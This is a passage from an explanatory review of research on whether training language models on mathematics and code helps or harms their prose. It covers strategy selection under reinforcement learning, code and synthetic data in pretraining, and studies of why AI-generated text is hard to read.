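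Other researchers dispute that training adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but other problems stopped being solvable, so the total hid the gains. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. In their experiments, training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training on hard problems did the most to extend what a model could solve, but long training on them caused forgetting on the easy ones. This forgetting can outweigh the gains in a subject the base model already knows well, such as ordinary mathematics, while in an unfamiliar subject there is less to forget, so the gains are visible.

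It is also hard to show that an ability is new. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and training raises this to once in 100. The chance of at least one success in 256 attempts rises from 23% to 92%. In a test with 256 attempts, the problem would probably count as unsolvable before training and solvable afterwards, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally.

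### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues try to explain transfer, forgetting and the dispute over new abilities with one mechanism. They divide solving a problem into two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. A model can fail because it picks an unsuitable strategy or because it makes a mistake in carrying it out. Their theory is mainly about how training changes the choice of strategy.

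They first looked at which strategies a model uses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, then had the original and trained versions each answer 240 questions in mathematics, code and science, 16 times per question. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the main strategy of each answer and grouped similar strategies. During the grouping, it couldn't see which version had written an answer or whether the answer was right. Answers that differed only in notation or a calculation error counted as the same strategy.

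After training, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers in a list that are at least a certain distance apart. In 16 answers, the original model used a fast search through sorted values eight times, a slow comparison of every pair six times, and a third method twice. The trained model used the fast search in all 16 of its answers.

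However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. Training may have taught the model new strategies, but 16 answers are too few to tell. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers, and one that it uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance. A second batch of 16 answers from the original model would also contain some strategies missing from the first.

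Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two steps more directly. They used Countdown because a program can list every solution to a puzzle, and they grouped the solutions by their opening move, such as "4 ×". As a small Qwen model trained, its success rate in one attempt rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of all possible solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. When the researchers supplied opening moves that the trained model rarely chose, it completed a solution of the required kind 21% of the time, compared with 2% without this help. An earlier version of the model, given openings in the same way, managed only 11%, so training had made the model better at completing solutions that it now rarely started.

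### How the choice of strategy could transfer

Cheng and colleagues prove that how training on one set of problems changes a model's choice of strategy on a new request depends on which strategies work on the training problems, which strategies the base model already tends to use, and how similar the new request looks to the training problems.

The theorem measures similarity as the overlap between the model's internal representations of two requests. An overlap of 0 means that they are unrelated, and identical requests have an overlap of 1. To find out how strongly training supports a strategy on the new request, one adds up the overlaps with all the training problems that the strategy can solve. If training continues long enough, with only a tiny penalty for moving away from the base model, the strategies with the highest total survive and all others disappear. The survivors keep the same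 proportions relative to one another as in the base model. The chance of choosing a suitable strategy is then:

(base model's chance of choosing a strategy that is both favoured and suitable) ÷ (base model's chance of choosing any favoured strategy)

As an invented example of how this could affect writing, suppose that on some writing prompt a base model plans first 20% of the time, writes straight off 70% of the time, and enumerates cases (works through a list of possibilities) 10% of the time. Mathematics training favours planning and enumerating equally, so the two grow in proportion until they replace writing straight off. Planning rises to 67% (20 ÷ 30) and enumerating to 33%. The model now uses a suitable strategy more often for a long report that needs a plan (67% of the time instead of 20%), but never does for a spontaneous, conversational piece that only works when written straight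 off (down from 70%).

Real training stops well before this limit. The theorem also covers the earlier stages, where each strategy's starting share is multiplied by the factor by which training has favoured it, raised to the power of the overlap. Suppose there is one training problem, and training has made planning and enumerating four times as likely on it, relative to writing straight off. Their shares on the writing prompt are then multiplied by 4 if the overlap is 1, or by the square root of 4, which is 2, if the overlap is 0.5. Finally, all the shares are rescaled to add up to 100%.

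| Strategy (invented figures) | Before training | Partway, overlap 0.5 | Partway, overlap 1 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan first | 20% | 31% | 42% | 67% |
| Write straight off | 70% | 54% | 37% | 0% |
| Enumerate cases | 10% | 15% | 21% | 33% |

Similarity makes a big difference partway through training. If training continues indefinitely, the degree of similarity hardly matters, because even a slight positive overlap eventually removes the unfavoured strategy. If the overlap is exactly zero, nothing changes. The result of indefinite training is therefore a poor guide to how much a short course of mathematics training would affect prose.

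Most writing tasks allow more than one strategy, so a shift towards the best one can still make the results worse. Suppose that planning leads to a good piece 60% of the time, writing straight off 50%, and enumerating 5%, and that training doesn't make the model better at any of them. Before training, the model writes a good piece 47.5% of the time. In the limit, this falls to about 42%, even though the model plans more than three times as often, because it also enumerates more often and no longer writes straight off.

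The theorem makes the strong simplifying assumptions that all tasks share a fixed list of strategies, that the model's representations of requests don't change during training, and that the training problems don't overlap with one another. Nobody has measured such overlaps between mathematics problems and essay prompts.

The same theory also suggests why training on the model's own answers might preserve more of its existing ways of working than imitation does. Reinforcement learning supports every strategy that leads to a correct answer, whereas supervised fine-tuning supports only the strategies in the examples. In the illustration, if a teacher's solutions always enumerated cases, fine-tuning on them would eventually make the model always enumerate them too, even though planning would have worked equally well.

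The theory can also explain why researchers disagree about whether training gives models new abilities. Training can increase the number of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts by making a rare strategy more common, or reduce it by eliminating one. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the share of problems that Qwen solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% on a reasoning task called BoxNet and fell from 90% to 83% on AIME 2024. The AIME drop comes from just two problems. The original model had solved one of them three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once, so the drop could easily be chance.

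### The same training on two models

The theory implies that identical training can affect models differently if they start with different preferences. Cheng and colleagues also trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same mathematics problems with the same reinforcement learning, then tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. On eight of the 14, one model improved and the other got worse. The table shows some of these results and, for comparison, one mathematics benchmark.

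| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
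| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Some of the opposite changes were small, such as on one medical test, where Qwen gained 0.9 points and Gemma lost 0.5. But the differences in planning, common sense and tool use are large enough to make general claims about mathematics training risky. Planning improved in Qwen and got worse in Gemma, so a researcher who tested only one model would have reached a conclusion that the other contradicts.

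None of the 14 benchmarks measures prose. IFEval is probably the closest, because it uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. Both models scored lower on it after training, though Gemma lost only 1.2 points.

The two models started at different stages of training, which could explain part of the contrast. Qwen was a base model, while Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions. Qwen's jump from 11.8 to 53.6 on questions about a passage is so large that it probably came partly from learning to give a usable answer. Gemma also gained only two points on MATH500, compared with Qwen's twelve, so the training may have changed it less. The researchers counted strategies only for Qwen, so there is no direct evidence that different strategies caused the different results.

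In one of Qwen's failures, a habit does seem to have spread to a task where it did harm. The habit was continuing to work on a problem, which may help in mathematics. The tool-use test included a request for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response was a single call to a software tool. The original Qwen model made the call and stopped. The trained model made the same call, then invented further steps of the exchange and repeated the call, which made its response wrong.

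Supervised fine-tuning caused wider damage when Cheng and colleagues trained both models on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the solutions suited the smaller Qwen model better than Gemma because they came from a model in the same family. Some scores fell to exactly zero, which looks more like a failure to answer in the required format than a complete loss of knowledge.

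### From puzzles to mathematics

If habits carry over between tasks, it should be possible to improve a model's mathematics by training it on other tasks. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tried this with OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned mathematics in earlier training. They trained it further on only four kinds of logic puzzle.

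The model started with almost no ability to solve the puzzles, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions by a stronger DeepSeek model. They then used reinforcement learning to make two versions. One got the ordinary reward for solving puzzles. The other also got a bonus for correct solutions with unusual reasoning, measured by how unlikely the fine-tuned model was to write the most surprising parts. They tested all the versions on 100 very hard problems from OlymMATH, an olympiad-style benchmark.

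| Version | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.5% | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions | 2.7% | 23% |
| Then ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29% |
| Or reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36% |

The rise from 16% to 36% is impressive for training that included no mathematics. The best version solved 29 problems that the starting model had missed, but failed on five that the starting model had solved. The results in the one-attempt column are less impressive, since even the best version would usually fail with only one try.

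The reasoning traces suggest which habits carried over from the puzzles to mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label short stretches of text as planning, calculating, checking, backtracking and so on. On the hard mathematics problems, the starting model checked its work only 0.1 times per answer on average and almost never backtracked. After fine-tuning to imitate the puzzle solutions, it checked four times per answer and began to propose ideas tentatively and sometimes abandon them.

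The first stage only partly fits the view, because the model learned from a stronger model and picked up habits it had rarely shown before. The reinforcement learning that followed is a better example of shifting between existing habits. It made the model calculate and check more, in longer unbroken runs, and cut tentative proposals by 70% and backtracking by 80%. Gandhi and colleagues found the opposite on Countdown, where training made backtracking more common. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has become good at the training puzzles usually picks the right approach first, so changing course rarely increases its reward. On a harder problem, its first approach is more likely to fail, and the model has become less likely to try another.

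The bonus fully restored backtracking and partly restored tentative proposals. But the evidence that this caused the extra success is weak. On the 16 problems that the bonus version solved and the ordinary version didn't, the relevant patterns appeared in only 11 of the bonus version's 512 attempts, and three of those 11 succeeded. Maniparambil and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one small model and one method of reinforcement learning.

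### Whether the same thing happens in prose

These researchers all studied tasks with right answers. No one has yet shown that mathematics training shifts a model towards particular ways of writing an essay or a story, or that readers prefer the result. Evidence on other open-ended tasks isn't very encouraging. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that reasoning traces learned through reinforcement learning help much less with general question answering than with problems whose answers can be checked.

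The view is most plausible for the parts of writing that most resemble mathematics, such as planning and consistency. For example, a model that has learned to check its work might detect that a character's age changes halfway through a story. But the theory assumes that each strategy either suits a task or doesn't, and people often disagree about whether a piece of writing is good.

The theory's flexibility is also a weakness, because it can explain either an improvement or a decline in prose by the strategies that training favoured. To test it properly, researchers would need to record how often a model plans, drafts or revises on a set of writing prompts, and how good the results are with each approach. They could then predict which prompts would benefit from mathematics training, train the model, and ask readers to compare writing from before and after without knowing which is which. Cheng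 and colleagues' method of grouping answers by strategy could probably be adapted for the first step, though it would be harder to judge whether two stories use the same strategy than whether two programs do.

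## The view that mathematics, code and prose share structure a model can learn once

If training on mathematics mostly strengthens ways of working that a model already has, the model must have acquired them during pretraining. Some researchers think it can acquire them from several kinds of material. Code, mathematics and prose all contain structures nested inside others, references to things mentioned much earlier, things that change and must be tracked, and steps whose order matters. In "The keys to the cabinet that my brother built are missing", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", although seven words separate them. In much the same way, a closing bracket in a program matches an earlier opening one. On this view, a model that learns to make such connections in code needs less training on prose to learn to make them in prose.

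Researchers can test this view by pretraining models from scratch on different mixtures of data. Far more of these experiments have varied the amount of code than the amount of mathematics, although some researchers have continued pretraining existing models on mathematical text. Nearly all the experiments measure reasoning, grammar or text prediction rather than the quality of prose, and the models are tiny by current standards.

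### Adding code to the training text

Developers were adding code to the training data of general-purpose models well before anyone had carefully measured its effects. To measure them, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). The baseline was trained on 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from a collection without code. The best recipe for general use began with equal amounts of code and text, then switched to text with a little code.

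This recipe scored 8.2% higher than the baseline on natural-language reasoning and 4.2% higher on world knowledge. These are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54. The reasoning tests involved tasks such as answering questions, completing sentences and working out what a pronoun refers to, so they provide little evidence about how well a model writes prose.

The study also reports a 6.6% improvement in the quality of generated text, its closest measure of writing. A model judge compared answers to 200 open-ended requests, and the models trained with code won 6.6 percentage points more often than they lost, a difference of about 13 answers. If 29% of the comparisons were ties, as in a later test in the same study, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The figure also comes from two other recipes, not the one that gained 8.2%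 and 4.2%.

The effect depended heavily on the share of code. In a separate set of small models, each trained on 200 billion tokens, replacing a quarter of the text with code raised reasoning scores by 3.4% and lowered world knowledge by 3.4%. With three quarters code, reasoning held up but world knowledge was 31% lower. With only code, reasoning fell by 18.3% and world knowledge by 86%. The loss of knowledge is unsurprising, because the code displaced text that contained facts. But reasoning in English held up even when the models were trained on only a quarter as much text, which is fairly good evidence that they learned something from code that helps with it.

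Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the effect of adding code from the effect of having less text. In one set of experiments, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens, 0% to 90% of them code. In another, they trained every model on 132 billion tokens of ordinary text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code, and trained comparison models with extra text in place of the code. All the models had about 374 million parameters, and each mixture had five runs with different random starting points.

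Code helped with structured tasks. After fine-tuning, models that had read more code were better at translating English sentences into logical formulas. In the test with the largest effect, the trend implies a gain of about 15 percentage points in accuracy from no code to all code. The models had become better at working out who did what to whom, not just at writing tidy notation, since more code generally didn't make the brackets in their formulas balance more often. Code also improved arithmetic, although with a fixed total amount of training the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

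Models with more code in their training were less accurate at other tasks: turning active sentences into passive ones, identifying the shared meaning of word parts (the "pyr" in "pyre" and "pyrotechnics"), working out what an indirect reply implies, answering general-knowledge questions and reasoning about imaginary situations. This happened even when the amount of ordinary text stayed the same, so a loss of text can't fully explain the decline. The passive-voice task is the closest of these to writing because the model has to produce an English sentence, but the sentences are artificial and the task is still very different from writing an essay.

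Both studies found that a model's knowledge declines as the share of code rises and that some kinds of reasoning improve, so they disagree less than they seem to. Aryabumi and colleagues also ended their best recipe with a long period of mostly text, which may have made up for some of what the code displaced.

Code is an imperfect test of shared structure because programmers write comments in English. A model might learn about explanation from a comment such as "sort the list first, so that duplicates end up together", and nothing from the program around it. Petty and colleagues left the comments in, and they suspect that pairing code with an English description may be part of what helps. Consistent with this, Aryabumi and colleagues found that in models trained only on code, replacing 15% of the code with material that mixes code and English, such as question-and-answer threads and notebooks,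 raised reasoning scores by 6.3%.

### Starting with music or brackets

Some researchers have avoided this problem by first training a model on material that contains no prose. In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on one kind of material. They then froze it so that it could learn a Spanish vocabulary but nothing new about how words relate to one another. Any help with those relations therefore had to come from the earlier material.

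They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. Lower is better.

| First training material | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, in realistic proportions | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Matching pairs, always nested | 171 |
| Matching pairs that can cross | 170 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |
| English | 85 |
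| Spanish | 52 |

Code helped a lot even without comments. The researchers also made sure that no two languages shared any tokens, so English words in variable names couldn't explain the gain.

Both artificial languages consist of numbers that appear twice, like an opening and a closing bracket. In one, the inner pair must close before the outer pair, as in ordinary mathematics. In the other, pairs can cross. The two languages helped equally, so the skill that carried over may have been looking back for a matching number rather than handling nesting.

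Freezing the network isolates what carries over, but in normal training every part of a model keeps learning. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (Nomura, 2026) tested this normal case with a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In a model with only about 33,000 parameters, training on piano music, then English poetry, then Wikipedia gave 17.5% lower perplexity than starting with Wikipedia. The advantage was 5.5% in a model with about 400,000 parameters that was trained until it stopped improving.

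*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) tested bracket languages on much larger transformers. Training on such data before ordinary pretraining is now called pre-pretraining. The language that worked best had many types of bracket, which could cross, as in ([)]. A billion-parameter model trained on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on web text needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to predict text as well as a model trained only on web text did after 1.63 billion. That is about 33% fewer tokens, and each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

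Among the experiment's controls, random strings and repeating strings such as 123123 both made later learning worse in smaller models. Hu and colleagues also generated sequences that copied the bracket language's short-range statistics (which symbols tend to follow which) without its matching rule. These didn't work as well as the bracket language, so the rule itself seems to matter.

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, replaced brackets with simple exercises such as sorting a sequence, removing duplicates or merging two sequences. After a short course of these, models matched ordinary training with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the usual code or 86% of the usual mathematics. Such simple exercises helped with all three subjects, which is some evidence that the subjects share structure.

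However, the benefit was in different parts of the model for code and natural language. For code alone, it was mostly in the attention layers, which move information from one position in a text to another. For natural language, it was mostly in the layers that process each position separately. So the exercises may have taught the models several things, one of which helped with code and another with prose.

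### A cellular-automaton experiment, step by step

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, went further from language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, according to a rule about each cell's neighbours. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life. The researchers made and used their training data as follows:

1. They filled a 12-by-12 grid at random, giving each cell one of ten possible states.
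2. They created a small neural network with random settings to serve as the rule. It looks at a cell and its eight neighbours and chooses the cell's next state.
3. They applied the rule repeatedly and recorded every grid.
4. They compressed the record with gzip, a common file-compression program, and discarded it if it shrank to half its size or less. Records that compress well are too predictable to teach much.
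5. They cut each grid into 36 blocks of two by two cells. Four cells with ten states each can form 10,000 different blocks, so each block became one of 10,000 symbols.
6. They trained a language model to predict the next symbol, using 164 million symbols in total. Each sequence had a new rule, so the model couldn't rely on memory. It had to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it.
7. They discarded the parts of the model specific to those symbols, kept everything else, and trained it on ordinary text.

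A three-billion-parameter model trained first on automata and then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text had a final perplexity about 6% lower than that of a model trained only on the text. It needed about 62% as many tokens to reach the text-only model's final perplexity. In another comparison, automata worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of English, which is hard to explain if the benefit came only from extra training.

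The effect on reasoning was much smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 36.6% without the automata.

### Whether the savings are real

Part of the benefit may come from fixing a poor starting point. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (October 2026), Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues repeated one of the automaton experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and got a similar result, a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then made the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training much smaller. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, more than the automata had, and the models trained with and without automata became indistinguishable in performance. They hadn't adjusted the amount of automaton data to suit the new starting point, so this experiment alone doesn't rule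 out a benefit from the automata.

They then tuned both the starting point and the amount of artificial data. Brackets and automata still helped models trained on only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage had disappeared by one billion tokens. This suggests that the artificial data teaches something relevant to language, but that a model soon learns the same thing from text.

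Stern and colleagues also tested whether training on artificial data is a good use of computation. When total computation was fixed, using part of it on brackets, automata or code never made a model significantly better at predicting text. Even when text was scarce, training again on the same 100 million tokens worked better than adding artificial data. The models also began to lose what they had learned from the artificial data as soon as they switched to text. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented this loss but didn't reliably improve text prediction.

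The benefit of training on brackets first can also depend on chance. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, 2026) tested bracket languages as a first stage before training in six European languages, running each experiment three times with different random choices. The smallest models were tested on 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and method of splitting text into tokens. Brackets helped in all three runs for 20 combinations, hurt in all three for six, and gave results that changed from run to run for the other 22. English was unusually favourable, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations, and most earlier work on training transformers on brackets first had used English.

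The best evidence that the benefit survives in larger models comes from Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with up to seven billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens, then averaged each model's scores on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. A three-billion-parameter model trained on brackets first scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text. The same model trained without brackets scored 62.0 after 84 billion, so the brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens of text.

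These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stern and colleagues. The two teams used different models and text, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting point, which mattered so much in the automaton experiment. They also ran most of their comparisons only once. Even if the gains are real, they are small. The average advantage was 1.3 points for the three-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points for the seven-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture of text.

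### What carries over, and whether it would improve prose

Hu and colleagues thought that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar, and their models got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated this test with three sizes of model and four mixtures of training text. The improvement was larger than the normal fluctuation during training in only one of the 12 cases.

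The effect was clearer on a task in which a model must repeat a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. All 12 models improved, seven of them by more than the normal fluctuation. Gains on other benchmarks were also largest where the answer depended on the preceding passage. This fits the older LSTM result, in which crossing pairs helped as much as nested ones. If the ability to find something earlier in a text carries over, it might help a model remember which character in a story has a letter, but it has no obvious connection with style.

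Not every exercise that involves looking back helps. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing duplicates, an exercise that had helped in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, lowered average benchmark scores by 7.2 points. They suggest that a model can remove duplicates by tracking which symbols have appeared, without finding where they appeared.

If brackets and mathematics teach a model the same thing, adding mathematics to the training text should make the brackets less useful. Yamaguchi and colleagues raised the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17%, but the advantage from brackets hardly changed, going from 1.9 to 2.0 points. The extra mathematics apparently didn't teach what the brackets taught. When they removed web text and left only code and mathematics, the advantage fell to 0.2 points. The code and mathematics may have made the brackets redundant, but the models had also read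 very little English, and the benchmarks are in English.

None of these experiments on music, brackets and automata had readers judge the models' writing. Lower perplexity means a model predicts existing text better, including dull text. Perplexity can fall because the model becomes more confident about common phrases, which wouldn't make its own writing more original or better paced. The benchmarks don't measure writing quality any better, since most of their questions have a fixed set of answers.

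The models were small, which is another reason for caution in applying the results to the strongest current models, which train on vastly more text. If a billion tokens are enough to erase the advantage of starting with brackets, a model trained on trillions has probably learned from prose itself how to look back and keep track of things. Code and mathematics might still teach such a model to follow longer chains of dependence than most prose contains. Pretraining two models of that size to find out would be extremely expensive, which is one reason researchers instead try to trace which training documents influence a finished model's answers.

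## The view that training for mathematics and code makes prose worse

Many people feel that AI-generated text has recently become harder to understand, and some researchers suspect that training on mathematics and code is partly to blame. If mathematics, code and prose share structure, however, this training should help prose, or at least not harm it.

Training for mathematics and code could make prose worse because the reward does nothing to keep the model's language easy to read. A program that checks only the answer to a mathematics problem gives a clear solution and an unreadable one the same score. The mixture of English and Chinese in R1-Zero's reasoning is an extreme example. If a model is also rewarded for using fewer words, its language may gradually become terse, dense and tiring to read.

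### What makes recent models hard to read

The most detailed evidence comes from *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026), which is based on text from 14 models. Nine were among the strongest available or close to them: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

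Twelve of the models each held ten casual conversations with another language model playing the user, on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40. The nine stronger models also looked for bugs in five software projects and explained their fixes. All 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 essays in total.

Clark and colleagues then counted features that earlier research had linked to difficulty in reading. The examples below come from the models' replies.

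| Feature | Example | Why it can slow a reader down |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | "Every behavioral test was verified red" | Unpredictable words take longer to read |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader must work out which nouns belong together |
| Long dependencies | "A cat who can always get up and away is" | The reader must remember "cat" until the verb arrives |
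| Inanimate subject with an animate verb | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers expect an animal or person to do the eating |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader first takes the word for a noun |
| Clause without an optional "that" | "the job you hate" | Nothing marks where the clause begins |

All of these are harmless when used occasionally, so their frequency matters. All nine stronger models used rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with animate verbs, more often than people did. But for these two features, the human writing came only from top-scoring essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. A good newspaper columnist probably also uses both more often than these students do, so the gap doesn't show that the models' essays are hard to read.

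In conversation, text from most of the nine models also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more clauses without "that" than film and television subtitles. This comparison is also imperfect, because subtitles record spoken dialogue, which tends to be simpler than written advice.

Clark and colleagues avoided some of these problems by comparing each text with a paraphrase of itself. They made the paraphrase by machine-translating every sentence into Japanese and back into English, which roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature was rarer after translation, the model had used it where another wording was available. In text from nearly all the stronger models, rare word pairs became less common, and so, mostly, did nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects with animate verbs, and clauses without "that". Translation tends to make any text plainer, but it had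 much less effect on the Llama models' text, so the method doesn't produce large differences automatically.

The effects were smaller in essays, the closest of the three settings to ordinary prose. Translation left dependencies in the essays about as long or slightly longer, and significantly changed the number of stacked nouns for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges may demand more compression than a single request. If so, the problem mainly affects chat and coding help. They inferred difficulty from the features and did not test how well people understood the texts.

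The small Olmo models offer a hint about the role of training. The change in rare word pairs after translation was smallest for the base model, larger for the Instruct version, and largest for Think, the reasoning version, where it matched the strongest models. However, Think learned partly by imitating two other reasoning models (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*), so it may have copied their style. Its developers made Instruct by further training an early version of Think on broader examples without reasoning traces, so Instruct's plainer language suggests that later training can undo some of the effect.

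### The information-density hypothesis

Clark and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the training rewards. Human language is a compromise between what is easy to produce and what is easy to understand. For example, people are more likely to include an optional "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. A base model learns such habits from human text, but later training for mathematics, code and reasoning doesn't reward keeping them. Models are also under pressure to fit more information into fewer words, because they can handle only a limited amount of text at once and long texts take a lot of computation to process.

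They think this pressure is more likely to come from verifiable rewards than from training on people's preferences, which earlier researchers found to favour longer answers.

Clark and colleagues tested whether pressure for brevity changes a model's grammar by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty for every token. With a penalty of 0.03, a correct ten-token sentence containing "the book the professor wrote" scores 0.70, while the equally correct version with "the book that the professor wrote" has one more token and scores 0.67, so training favours the shorter one.

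In half the runs, a second penalty discouraged the model from moving away from its original behaviour. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of choosing the shorter version by:

e^(length penalty × tokens saved ÷ strength of the second penalty)

The second penalty had a strength of 0.04. If the shorter version saved one token and the model originally chose it half the time, the model would end up choosing it 56% of the time with a length penalty of 0.01, 68% with 0.03 and 92% with 0.1.

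In the experiment, the model used the shorter versions more as the length penalty rose. Without the second penalty, any length penalty made it drop "that" more than 98% of the time in the two "that" constructions it had practised. The habit also spread to constructions it hadn't practised, such as "so that" and "sure that". Of four unrelated choices the researchers tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", and only without the second penalty.

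This is good evidence that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, including in sentences unlike those it trained on. The model did no mathematics, though, so this isn't evidence that mathematics training has the same effect. Dropping "that" is also a much milder change than stacking nouns or writing that a conversation "eats its tail".

The argument hasn't established that mathematics training creates pressure for brevity. Rewarding correct answers doesn't do so by itself, and models often solve more problems when they can write more. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model on mathematics with different limits on answer length. Its average mathematics score was 28.7% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens and 39.8% with one of about 8,000. Pressure for brevity may therefore come mostly from developers who want to save computation,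 and they could apply it to any subject.

One result from the sentence experiment supports a weaker version of the view that this training harms prose. With neither penalty, the share of shorter versions ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on random choices in training. A reward that ignores style can apparently let style drift far from human habits, though not in any particular direction.

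Olmo's developers have also released a version of the base model trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Researchers could test the view more directly by counting the same features in that version's essays and in the base model's.

### Personal writing and OpenAI's first reasoning model

There were signs as early as 2024 that training for mathematics and code could make prose worse. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first model trained by reinforcement learning to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Human trainers compared answers from o1-preview, an early version, and GPT-4o without knowing which model had written which. They strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the trainers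 preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

This is a rare case of people, rather than a model, comparing a reasoning model's writing with an ordinary model's. But OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of mathematics training. The announcement doesn't list o1's training tasks, and the two models may have differed in other ways, such as how much they were trained on everyday requests. The result is also two years old, and OpenAI has since replaced o1 with much stronger models.

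### Following instructions

Part of a writer's job is to follow the brief. Fu and colleagues tested this skill in 23 reasoning models by adding requirements to 420 mathematics problems, such as using no commas or ending with a particular phrase, and using a program to check whether the answers complied. The best model met every requirement on only 50.7% of the problems.

That figure doesn't isolate mathematics training, but a second experiment mostly does. Fu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models only on mathematics, either by having them imitate a stronger model's solutions or by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of problems on which each model met every requirement.

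| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | With a small bonus for format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 7.9% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 8.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |

Most of the declines are small. After reinforcement learning, the first model complied on two fewer problems out of 420. The second complied on 23 fewer, a substantial loss, but most of that loss disappeared when training also gave the model a small bonus for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Its average mathematics score rose from 13.6% to 28.4% without the bonus and to 24.8% with it.

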